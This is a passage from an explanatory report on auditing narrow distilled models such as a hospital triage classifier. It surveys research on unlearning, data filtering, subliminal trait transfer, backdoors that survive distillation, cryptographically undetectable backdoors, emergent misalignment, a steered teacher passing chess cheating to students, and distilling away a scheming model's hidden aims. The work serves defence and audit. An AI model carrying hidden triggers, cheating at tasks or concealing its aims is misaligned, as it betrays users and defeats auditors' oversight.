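A student that starts with random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed an ability in the teacher before distilling the teacher into such a student. They tried three ways of suppressing it: raising the teacher's error on the unwanted examples, training it to give every possible answer the same probability, and scrambling its internal values on those examples. With the equal-probability method, the arithmetic model's accuracy fell from 87% to about 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction.

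In relearning tests, the students regained the unwanted ability much more slowly than their teachers, for all three methods and for both languages and arithmetic. Some were almost as slow as models trained without the unwanted data. The weakest result came from the scrambling method on arithmetic, where the teacher kept only 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and still got about 7% of the unwanted ones right.

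The order of the two steps matters. Hinton's students learned to recognise digits they had never seen because the teacher's probabilities still contained information about them. Lee and colleagues removed that information from the teacher's outputs before the student could copy it. (Students can also pick up some traits from training data that seems unrelated to them, which is a separate problem.)

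The full procedure takes as many training steps as building the original model, although it needs very little labelled data. Engineers can label less than 0.01% of the training data to suppress the ability, then distil on unlabelled text. To reduce the computing cost, Lee and colleagues developed a version called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model's weights instead of discarding them, then repairs the model by distillation:

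damaged weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · random noise

When α is 0, the weights don't change. As α rises towards 1, the old weights disappear, so the model relearns the removed ability more slowly but also takes longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning about as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing.

On Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, the advantage was smaller. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. This is plausible, but confirming it would require running a longer repair.

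Later work is encouraging, but it doesn't repeat the experiment. *SHRED* (2026) trains a language model on an altered version of its own outputs. After a short relearning attack, the model's score on the forgotten material rose by 0.15, compared with 0.47 and 0.67 for two standard unlearning methods and 0.05 for a reference model. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used distillation to make a model forget facts about certain images. Relearning with a fifth of the forgotten data raised the model's accuracy on those facts only from 29.3% to 30.6%. In both cases the developers attacked their own method, so a determined outsider might recover more of the forgotten material.

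Even if the original result holds for large models, it is not enough to support the containment argument. Lee's students were general language models that had lost one named ability, whereas an auditor of a triage student wants to know that it lacks almost every ability except triage. A student trained from scratch only on triage forms probably has few other abilities, but neither Lee's team nor Michaud's ran relearning tests on such a student.

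An auditor should also ask whether the student started from a pretrained model. Developers often start from one because it makes the student more competent. DeepSeek's small R1 models, for example, began as existing Qwen and Llama models, so they had broad abilities before they were trained on R1's outputs.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also remove the relevant text before they train a general model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for knowledge about biological weapons, using publicly available test questions as a harmless substitute for the dangerous information. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list, and in one version they then used a small classifier to choose which of those to remove. Filtering used less than 1%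 of the computing needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, 20 times as many as Lee and colleagues used. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after initial training. They also stayed resistant after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the other protections. This matters because a hospital that fine-tunes a certified model on its own records could restore a suppressed ability by accident.

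O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to filtering. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so computing power is hardly an obstacle, and they think an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A second protection helped with that, but no combination of protections withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and information in the prompt. Filtering seems to work better for precise knowledge than for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from many kinds of document.

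On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, where random guessing would score 25%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because an auditor might otherwise mistake good guessing for knowledge.

Filtering individual tokens from training data can remove more of an unwanted ability than filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medicine out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving biology. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no loss in other subjects.

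A model that does badly on medicine can still learn it quickly. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine, and measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. It compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal values, and with a new method that suppresses medicine throughout the original training by following every 50 ordinary steps with one that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. Its last two columns give the increase in loss on test questions before the fine-tuning attack, compared with an unfiltered model.

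| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Medical questions | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2,090,000 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

RMU reduced the model's performance on medical questions the most, but an attack using 150,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, was enough to undo its effect on predicting medical papers. An auditor who looked only at the scores before the attack would have picked the wrong model. Active suppression lasted much longer, but even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model.

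These figures seem to conflict with O'Brien's, where filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of retraining. The two teams used different subjects and model sizes, but the main reason for the difference is probably that they measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering O'Brien's questions requires particular facts. A certificate should therefore name the test as well as the amount of retraining.

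The table also complicates the use of a reference model, because the actively suppressed model was about 20 times slower to relearn medicine than the document-filtered one, which never saw most of the material. A relearning test measures how difficult an ability is to restore, which is what matters for misuse, but slow relearning doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

### What the hospital should choose

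Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads doctors' notes and returns one of three labels. Fine-tuning a general model would probably give the most accurate triage, because the model already understands medical English, but it leaves most of the model's other abilities in place. Pruning makes the model smaller and needs little extra data, but the model may perform worse until it is trained further, and nobody has measured which other abilities remain. The evidence that a chosen ability can be removed is strongest for training a new student model from scratch, but this method needs the most training, and the student may never read unusual notes as well.

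If the model stays on the hospital's own servers and can return only the three labels, a leftover ability to write computer code does little harm. Accurate triage then matters more, and fine-tuning is a reasonable choice. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can replace the output layer and retrain the model, so training a student model from scratch or filtering the training data may be worth the loss of accuracy.

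### When the one function is dangerous

Removing a model's other abilities does not help if the danger comes from the ability it was built for. In 2022 a small drug-discovery company found that its software for designing medicines could also design harmful molecules (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, 2022). The work began as a thought experiment (King's College London, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022). According to Patja, Sewell and colleagues (*Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, 2022), the software could design thousands of potential chemical weapons within hours, some of them at least as toxic as a known nerve agent.

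Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that using the software to design toxic molecules closely resembled the company's everyday work. Drug designers need to predict which molecules will harm people so that they can avoid them, and someone who wants to cause harm can use the same predictions. Removing that knowledge from the software would make it safer to publish but much worse at finding safe drugs.

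The result was a set of computer designs, which are far from being weapons. In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear unreasonable, partly because the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. He has a point that such a list would add little for someone who can already make a known agent. But his objection is about the designs' usefulness to an attacker, and doesn't make the software's function less hazardous.

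An auditor could correctly certify that this software only designs molecules and predicts their effects. To limit the danger, the company would still have to control who can use it, which goals they can set and which designs they can take away.

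## What a student inherits from its teacher

The third premise of the containment argument also requires that the student carry nothing hidden. Distillation makes this hard to guarantee, because a student can learn behaviors that nobody meant to teach it, and reading its training data may not reveal them. The student can also fail to inherit the teacher's safeguards.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

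*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a language model can pass on a preference through text unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on openly available models. In one case, they told a teacher model that it loved wolves and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply containing anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student was a copy of the same model and never saw the instruction about wolves. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time, while the best-performing student trained with the model's default instructions did so 50.4% of the time.

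In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess task that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. They steered a teacher to cheat, had it write number sequences, and trained students on them. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unsteered teacher, or from teachers steered in random directions, tried in at most 7.3% of games, so the increase must have come from something in the cheating teacher's numbers rather than from training on numbers in general.

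The same team found that a student can inherit a hidden trigger from a teacher that answers in French whenever a prompt contains a female name. A student trained on this teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The student can also inherit a skill. After the teacher had learned to count letters, training a student on its answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

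No student matched its teacher, and one skill transferred only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, but don't estimate how often it does. Even so, an auditor reading every line of those number sequences would have found nothing wrong.

### Why shared starting weights matter

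In all these experiments, teacher and student began as copies of one model. Cloud and colleagues proved that in this case, if the teacher has taken a small training step towards some trait, a small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from that trait, whatever the inputs are.

Training a student to match its teacher on one input can also move it toward the teacher on another. Suppose the teacher and student each compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at 1. Engineers train the teacher to give a higher output on the input (2, 1), which raises its weights to 1.2 and 1.1 and its output on that input from 3 to 3.5. The student then trains only on the input (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 2.3 and the student outputs 2. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.03 to each of the student's weights, which raises its output on (2, 1) from 3 to 3.09.

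For larger networks, let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. On the student's training inputs, the two networks' outputs differ by about JΔ. One step on the squared error, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

s = η · JᵀJΔ, so Δ · s = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A positive Δ · s means the student's weights have moved in broadly the same direction as the teacher's. The product is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on those inputs unchanged, to a first approximation.

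The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher. A student with weights 2 and 1 outputs 3 on the input (1, 1), so training it towards 2.3 lowers both weights by 0.07. Its output on (2, 1) then falls from 5 to 4.79, the opposite of what the teacher learned.

Most experiments have found no real transfer between different models. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no real transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models, in tests with three animals. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports some transfer between small models with different starting weights. The table gives its results for students trained on number sequences. The last two columns cover only the students that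 were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (points) | Largest rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
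| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The largest rises are the best of thousands of runs with different training settings, and most of these models have only 160 million parameters. Even so, the table shows that different starting weights do not guarantee that a student inherits nothing from its teacher. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text. A student trained on a teacher's written explanations may therefore be more likely to inherit its teacher's traits than one trained on numbers.

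Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. They found it when they used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of one small model. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on context. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the standing instructions used in its training did so only 12.9% of the time without them. Accidental transfer is therefore less likely to matter in use, but an auditor who tests with the wrong instructions could miss it.

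The theorem doesn't cover a triage classifier that starts from random weights and has a different design from its teacher. Small size alone wouldn't protect a classifier, since Cloud and colleagues produced the effect in a small digit classifier that shared its teacher's starting weights. The risk is highest when a hospital takes an open model, uses one copy to label its forms, and fine-tunes another copy on the labels.

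### Triggers that someone has planted

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors for language models mostly didn't survive distillation from teacher to student, but that ones designed to survive it worked on up to about 60% of attempts against the student.

What a student inherits depends heavily on what it learns from. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then distilled students on ordinary prompts, with no examples of the triggered refusal. The table shows how often each student refused when the trigger appeared.

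| Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (same size as teacher) | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B (same size as teacher) | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 0% | 56.5% |

This is awkward for distillation, which usually works well because of those same probabilities. Training on text instead isn't a complete defence, since the French trigger passed through sampled numbers in one of Dubiński's set-ups.

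The same study found that training a teacher for a test can raise its student's score on that test, even if the student trains only on numbers. On a difficult science test, a student scored 29.8% after learning from a teacher that had trained on the questions, and 28.3% after learning from one that hadn't. That is a difference of three questions out of 198, which could be due to chance. On an easier science test, where the teacher had trained only on separate practice questions, the scores were 56.3% and 47.4%, a difference much harder to attribute to chance. An auditor should therefore use questions that neither the student nor the teacher can have trained on.

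A student may also learn a backdoor from the training data alone. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained a trigger. They also trained students without a teacher on the same prompts, using human answers and adding refusals for the triggered prompts. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher refused 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, needed the teacher to learn the backdoor. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) planted a backdoor in image students by tampering with the pictures, even though the teacher had no backdoor.

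The student's backdoor may also differ from the teacher's. In the experiments by Sumit and colleagues, Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of a prompt responded to it anywhere, but their students responded only when it came at the end. Qwen teachers refused 99% of prompts that ended in *any* of the short nonsense strings the researchers tried, while their students refused 95% of prompts with the real trigger and 44% of those with the wrong strings. An auditor who found the teacher's trigger and tried it on the student in only one position might wrongly conclude that the student has no backdoor.

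### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

All of these researchers knew what they were looking for, but an auditor usually doesn't. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank's accuracy tests show nothing unusual because real applications almost never contain the secret pattern these changes create.

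One of their theorems applies to any classifier and any auditor who can only run it. The firm adds a check that treats part of each input as a possible digital signature for the rest, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can find even one input on which the honest and tampered classifiers differ, unless it has the key. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also depends on their existence. An auditor who examined the weights might still notice the added check.

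Their other main theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed, so that training adjusts only the output layer. The firm follows the training procedure exactly, using the right data, but draws the random weights from a doctored source. Even with all the weights and training data, no efficient method can tell the resulting network from one trained honestly. The proof assumes that some well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems. A version of the theorem for ReLU networks uses a related assumption from statistics.

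So a simple design does not protect against a dishonest supplier. However, the strongest theorem does not cover most networks in use, because their hidden layers are also trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The theorem also concerns networks with many inputs. If each of the dozen fields on a triage form has at most 1,000 possible values, the whole form holds at most about 120 bits, too few for an ordinary digital signature, which takes several hundred. A scan with thousands of pixels has enough room for one.

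A supplier could still plant something cruder in the triage classifier, such as a wrong answer for one exact combination of age, pulse and temperature. Random tests would almost certainly miss it. An advantage of a network small enough to verify is that a formal proof that no low-oxygen form gets "self-care" would rule out any trigger that produces that answer, because the proof covers every such form. If a well-hidden backdoor violates this property, a sound verifier can't prove the property and will most likely run out of time. Verifiers also time out on many networks without backdoors, so a timeout doesn't prove that a backdoor exists, but an auditor shouldn't count it in the supplier's favour.

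Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defences that don't require finding the backdoor. Training the network further may not help, because they show how to build a backdoor that survives any amount of ordinary training. Averaging the network's answers over slightly altered copies of each input works only if the auditor knows roughly how large a change the trigger needs. The supplier could also prove that it ran the agreed training with random numbers from the customer, but producing the proof takes much more computing than the training itself.

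A hospital that wants a small student can more simply train it in-house with its own random numbers. This costs little for a triage classifier but far too much for a leading general-purpose model. Training in-house doesn't help if someone has tampered with the teacher or the data.

### What the student fails to inherit

A student trained on a safe teacher's answers can become less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three smaller models on them. On a separate set of harmful prompts, the teacher gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. After fine-tuning, the students' rates of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5%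 to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, though the Llama increase could be chance. All three students also became worse at school mathematics.

The researchers suspect that the teacher's more thoughtful answers caused the harm. About a third of the teacher's answers carefully discussed topics close to the harmful subject instead of flatly refusing, and a small model may learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. Removing these answers reduced the harm and in some cases reversed it. The models still did worse at mathematics, which suggests that training on little except refusals had also made them forget things.

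A student's behavior also depends on the model it started from. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), small models learned to reason about safety from larger ones but still gave some unsafe answers. On those answers, the students' internal values stayed unusually close to those of their starting models. The researchers had each student write eight answers and kept the one least like its starting model, which cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests but somewhat reduced general ability. The unsafe behavior apparently came from the starting models, so evidence about the teacher wouldn't have revealed it.

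A classifier with three labels cannot refuse a request, but it can lose its teacher's ability to question an implausible input. A large model that reads a form with a pulse of 400 might reply that the number must be wrong. The classifier has to choose one of its three labels unless its designers add a fourth output or a separate check.

Compression can also concentrate errors on rare groups. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Sara Hooker and colleagues found that networks compressed by pruning and by rounding the weights could keep almost the same overall accuracy while doing much worse on groups that were uncommon in the training data. This finding doesn't automatically apply to distillation, but distillation may have a similar effect, since Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a distilled student became more gender-biased than its teacher. An overall error rate can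 hide such errors, just as it can hide a chat model's failures at one rare job, so the auditor needs a separate test for each group that matters.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a general model on one task can change how it behaves on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes and not mention them. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions. The effect went away when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so it depended on the apparent intention behind the code. Mansurov and colleagues note that a trainer can also tie the bad behaviour to a trigger, which would hide it from ordinary tests.

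This is a problem for general models fine-tuned for a narrow task. A hospital might fine-tune a chat model on old triage decisions, some of them careless or unfair, and test it only on triage. Those tests wouldn't show whether the training had changed the model's behaviour on other tasks.

None of these experiments used small students with fixed outputs. A triage classifier trained from scratch can't converse or give advice, so bad training examples should mostly cause bad triage, which triage tests can measure. A classifier built on a pretrained language model is harder to judge. It can still return only three labels, but fine-tuning might affect how it labels types of form that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

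### Whether distillation can leave bad aims behind

Some safety researchers hope to use distillation to remove a teacher's faults. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a capable model that learned during training to earn high scores by cheating, and that now behaves well only to pursue its own aims. Its developers had to train it on whatever tasks made it capable, but they can choose the tasks for distillation more freely. They can have it work on tasks where it behaves well, filter any remaining cheating out of the records, and train a weaker, trusted model on them. Distillation takes less compute than the original training, so they can try several versions.

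The same article gives three ways this could fail. The records might contain cheating or sabotage too subtle to notice. Harmless records might still contain enough information about the teacher for training to rebuild its internal structure, including its faults. Finally, the usual ways of training a capable model might tend to produce such aims anyway. Redwood Research calls the approach "mildly to moderately promising".

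What a student inherits depends heavily on its starting weights. The article's central example distils the model's skills back into the base model it came from, because that takes the least training. Teacher and student then share the same starting weights, the condition in which subliminal transfer is strongest. In that condition, Dubiński's chess students picked up a tendency to cheat from training on numbers alone. Optimists can fairly reply that this teacher cheated because researchers had steered it, and that nobody has shown a model passing on hidden long-term aims in this way. A student with different starting weights looks safer on present evidence, but it would need more training to reach the same ability.

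The hopeful case is stronger for a narrow student because it needs only one of its teacher's skills. Its developers can restrict the records to triage, and a classifier that returns one of three labels and remembers nothing between forms has very little ability to pursue an aim. If the teacher consistently underrates the pain of some group of patients, the student could still copy that error. This is a much more likely danger for a hospital, and the hospital can test for it.

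### What an auditor should ask for

The auditor needs to know the exact version of the teacher model and which weights the student started from. If both came from the same base model, the auditor should assume that traits can pass from teacher to student through data that looks harmless. If the student started from a different pretrained model, the auditor needs to examine that model too, since its unwanted behaviors may have survived.

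The supplier should also hand over the distillation data and say where the prompts came from, how it filtered them, and whether the student learned from text or from probabilities. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar proposal for a different purpose. They want leading AI companies to publish small distilled versions of their models, along with the weights, a description of the training data and the distillation scripts. The scripts are especially valuable for a small student because the auditor can rerun them with a different random seed and compare the new student with the original.

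None of these records can replace tests of the student itself. Sumit and colleagues recommend running teacher and student on the same inputs, trying suspected triggers in several positions, and training a reference student on the same prompts without the teacher. If the reference student shows the same habit, the habit probably came from the data. The auditor should test the student with the instructions it will have in deployment and look beyond the suspected trait, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often take on related traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify inherited traits from the change in a student's weights, without the training data. If this method proves reliable, it would help an auditor whose supplier won't share the data, provided the auditor can get the starting weights.

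## Keeping a certified model within its limits and joining it to others

A certificate for the triage classifier might cover only complete forms from adults, with every field inside a given range. The classifier doesn't enforce these limits and returns a label for whatever numbers it receives, including those from a child's form or a pulse of 4,000. The hospital has to keep forms outside the limits away from the classifier and decide how to handle them. It also has to check whether the certificate still applies after anyone retrains the classifier or sets it up to exchange data with other programs.

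### Checks on inputs and outputs

Engineers usually start from the limits of the whole system. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) first specifies the operating domain of an industrial system, then derives the conditions for the learned component from that domain. For the aircraft system ACAS Xu, Pagetti (2023) gives the domain as a fixed range for each input, such as distance or speed.

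A few lines of ordinary code can enforce ranges like these, and an auditor can read every line. But a range check tests only one field at a time. A temperature of 41°C and a pulse of 45 are each possible, yet a form with both may be so rare that the auditor's sample contained none. Programmers can add rules only for the combinations they think of.

Software can also restrict outputs. The classifier can return only its three labels, but a chat model needs a filter that blocks every token that wouldn't lead to a permitted answer. While the filter is running, the chat model always returns one of the three labels, though the filter doesn't make its choice more accurate. The hospital should probably allow a fourth answer, "refer to a nurse", so that neither model has to return one of the three labels when the right one is unclear.

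### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some inputs pass every range check and still differ from everything in the test sample. To catch them, engineers add a detector that scores how unusual each input is and rejects any that score above a threshold. The score might measure how uncertain the model's prediction is or how far the input is from the nearest training example.

Nobody can collect examples of every unfamiliar input in advance. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that this limits what a detector can learn, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) covers the subject at greater length. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. If 30% of the forms from a children's ward are identical to forms that adults might fill in, a detector that accepts every adult form must accept those too.

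Even without overlap, the 2024 paper proves that, in a simple case with a finite number of possible inputs, a training method can cope with every kind of unfamiliar input only if it can choose from practically every possible detector. A form with 20 yes-or-no fields can be completed in about a million ways. A detector can accept or reject each one, so there are about 2 to the power of a million possible detectors, and a small network can represent only a tiny fraction of them.

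A hospital doesn't need to detect every kind of strange form, so this theorem addresses a harder problem than the hospital faces. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, say that detection works reasonably well in practice. When they relax the requirement that one number of training examples be enough in every case, several of the negative results become positive. This is encouraging for developers, but it probably helps auditors less, because they may not know how many examples their own case requires.

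An imperfect detector can still be useful. For example, a clinic where 100 of every 10,000 forms are unfamiliar might use a detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar forms and 5% of ordinary ones. It would flag 90 unfamiliar forms and 495 ordinary ones, so nurses would read about 6% of all forms, and only about 15% of those would be unfamiliar. Ten unfamiliar forms would get through. Even if the classifier got all ten wrong, they would add 0.1 percentage points to its failure rate, compared with 1 point without the detector. However, the 90% comes from tests on the kinds of unfamiliar forms that testers thought of, and other kinds may be harder to detect.

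### A simple fallback

Rejecting an input is safe only if the system has a safe fallback. A rejected form can wait for a nurse to read it, but a car that rejects a camera image still has to steer. Control engineers often solve this with the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

In a lane-keeping system, the network might steer until the car comes within 30 cm of the line, when a monitor switches control to a simpler controller. Engineers have to prove that the simple controller can always recover from that position. They also have to allow for movement between checks, which is 5 cm if the car drifts sideways at half a metre per second and the monitor runs ten times a second. Given those proofs, the car stays in its lane however badly the network steers, so the network needs no separate proof of that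 property. The simple controller is usually more cautious, though, and switching too early makes less use of the network's abilities.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) used a related design for ACAS Xu, with pieces of the original lookup table as the fallback. It divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, each covering a small range of distances, angles and headings, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The corners of each box are entries in the table. For each box, verifiers tried to prove that the network could only give advice that the table gives at one or more of the corners. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advice at every corner, so the network had to match it exactly.

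A fast verifier resolved what it could in about 15 minutes, and slower ones took 48 to 63 hours on the rest. The system stores every box where the proof failed, along with the table's advice for it. In flight, the system checks whether the current encounter falls in a stored box. If so, it uses the table's advice, and otherwise it uses the network. The stored boxes take up well under 1 MB, while the full table needs gigabytes.

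Katz and colleagues had proved selected properties of such networks, whereas this design guarantees agreement with the table throughout the domain studied. This guarantee matters because the networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time overall but less often at short range, where a wrong turn is most dangerous.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built open versions of this design for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They ran the networks at every point on the table's grid (about 2.2 million for horizontal advice and 36.5 million for vertical) rather than proving anything about boxes. On average, the networks were right at 99.65% of the horizontal points and 97.77% of the vertical points, and the system stores the correct answers for the rest. It needs less than 5 MB for horizontal advice and about 230 MB for vertical advice,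 nearly all of which is stored answers. A full-scale system would be considerably larger.

This guarantee applies only at the grid points. When an encounter falls between grid points, the system uses the advice for the nearest one. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave continuous coverage to later work.

They also note that even their worst network could be certified this way, because the stored answers correct all its mistakes. So the guarantee comes entirely from the table, and the network just saves memory. A hospital could use this method by sorting each of the dozen fields into three bands, which would give 3¹² (531,441) possible forms. It could run the teacher on all of them and store the teacher's label wherever the student disagrees. The combined system would then match the teacher on every form, including the ones the teacher gets wrong.

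### When one component feeds another

Suppose an oximeter sends its readings straight to the classifier. The oximeter is certified to read within 2 points of the patient's true oxygen saturation, and the classifier is certified never to assign "self-care" to a form with a reading under 90%. Both can meet their certificates while a patient with a true saturation of 89% gets a reading of 91% and is sent home.

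Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to find such gaps. Each component promises a property G of its output, provided that its input meets a condition A. If the first component's output goes into the second, the argument holds only if

G₁ implies A₂.

The oximeter's guarantee doesn't ensure that every patient whose true saturation is under 90% has a reading under 90%. The hospital can fix the argument by proving the classifier's rule for every reading under 92%. A patient whose true saturation is under 90% must have a reading under 92%, so the rule then covers that patient. However, some healthier patients will also have to see a nurse.

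*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes conditions of this kind for the ACAS Xu networks. In some regions of sensor readings, a network is completely safe from a change of advice, and in others it is safe only for particular advice. If the sensors are guaranteed to keep their readings inside such a region, the two certificates can be combined. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) states that a formal proof depends on assumptions about both the model and its surroundings, which developers must show are valid.

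The argument is harder when a component's output affects its own next input. ACAS Xu's advice changes where the aircraft flies, and therefore its next readings. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed this loop and found the compressed system unsafe. The proofs about single pieces of advice were correct, but they didn't cover what happens when an aircraft follows a series of them.

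Failure bounds are easier to combine. If five components work in series and each fails at most 1 time in 1,000, then at least one of them fails at most

0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.005

of the time, or 5 times in 1,000. This doesn't require the failures to be independent, because overlapping failures only make the total smaller. The same sum applies to an agent that calls one model repeatedly. Fifty calls, each with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, could produce a failure in up to 5% of jobs.

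Each component needs a stricter test, as with separate bounds for many jobs. To be 95% confident that all five bounds hold together, the auditor needs 99% confidence in each, which takes about 4,600 tests without a failure instead of 2,995. The tests must also use the inputs that each component will actually receive. If the third component passed its tests on clean, typed notes but in use gets summaries written by the second, its bound may not hold, and the shift calculation for changed inputs applies inside the system as well.

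Testing the whole chain avoids both problems. If 2,995 cases go through all five components without a failure, the auditor can bound the failure rate of the entire system at 1 in 1,000, one-fifth of the bound obtained by adding the components' separate bounds. But this result applies only to the chain that was tested, so replacing one component means testing the whole chain again.

### Two students and one teacher

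A hospital might instead run two students side by side and call a nurse whenever they disagree. The danger is that both fail on the same form. If each fails on 1 form in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 form in a million.

Students distilled from one teacher are unlikely to be independent. Let p be each student's failure rate and β the share of its failures that come from the teacher and affect both students. A simple model used for machines with shared faults gives

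joint failure rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

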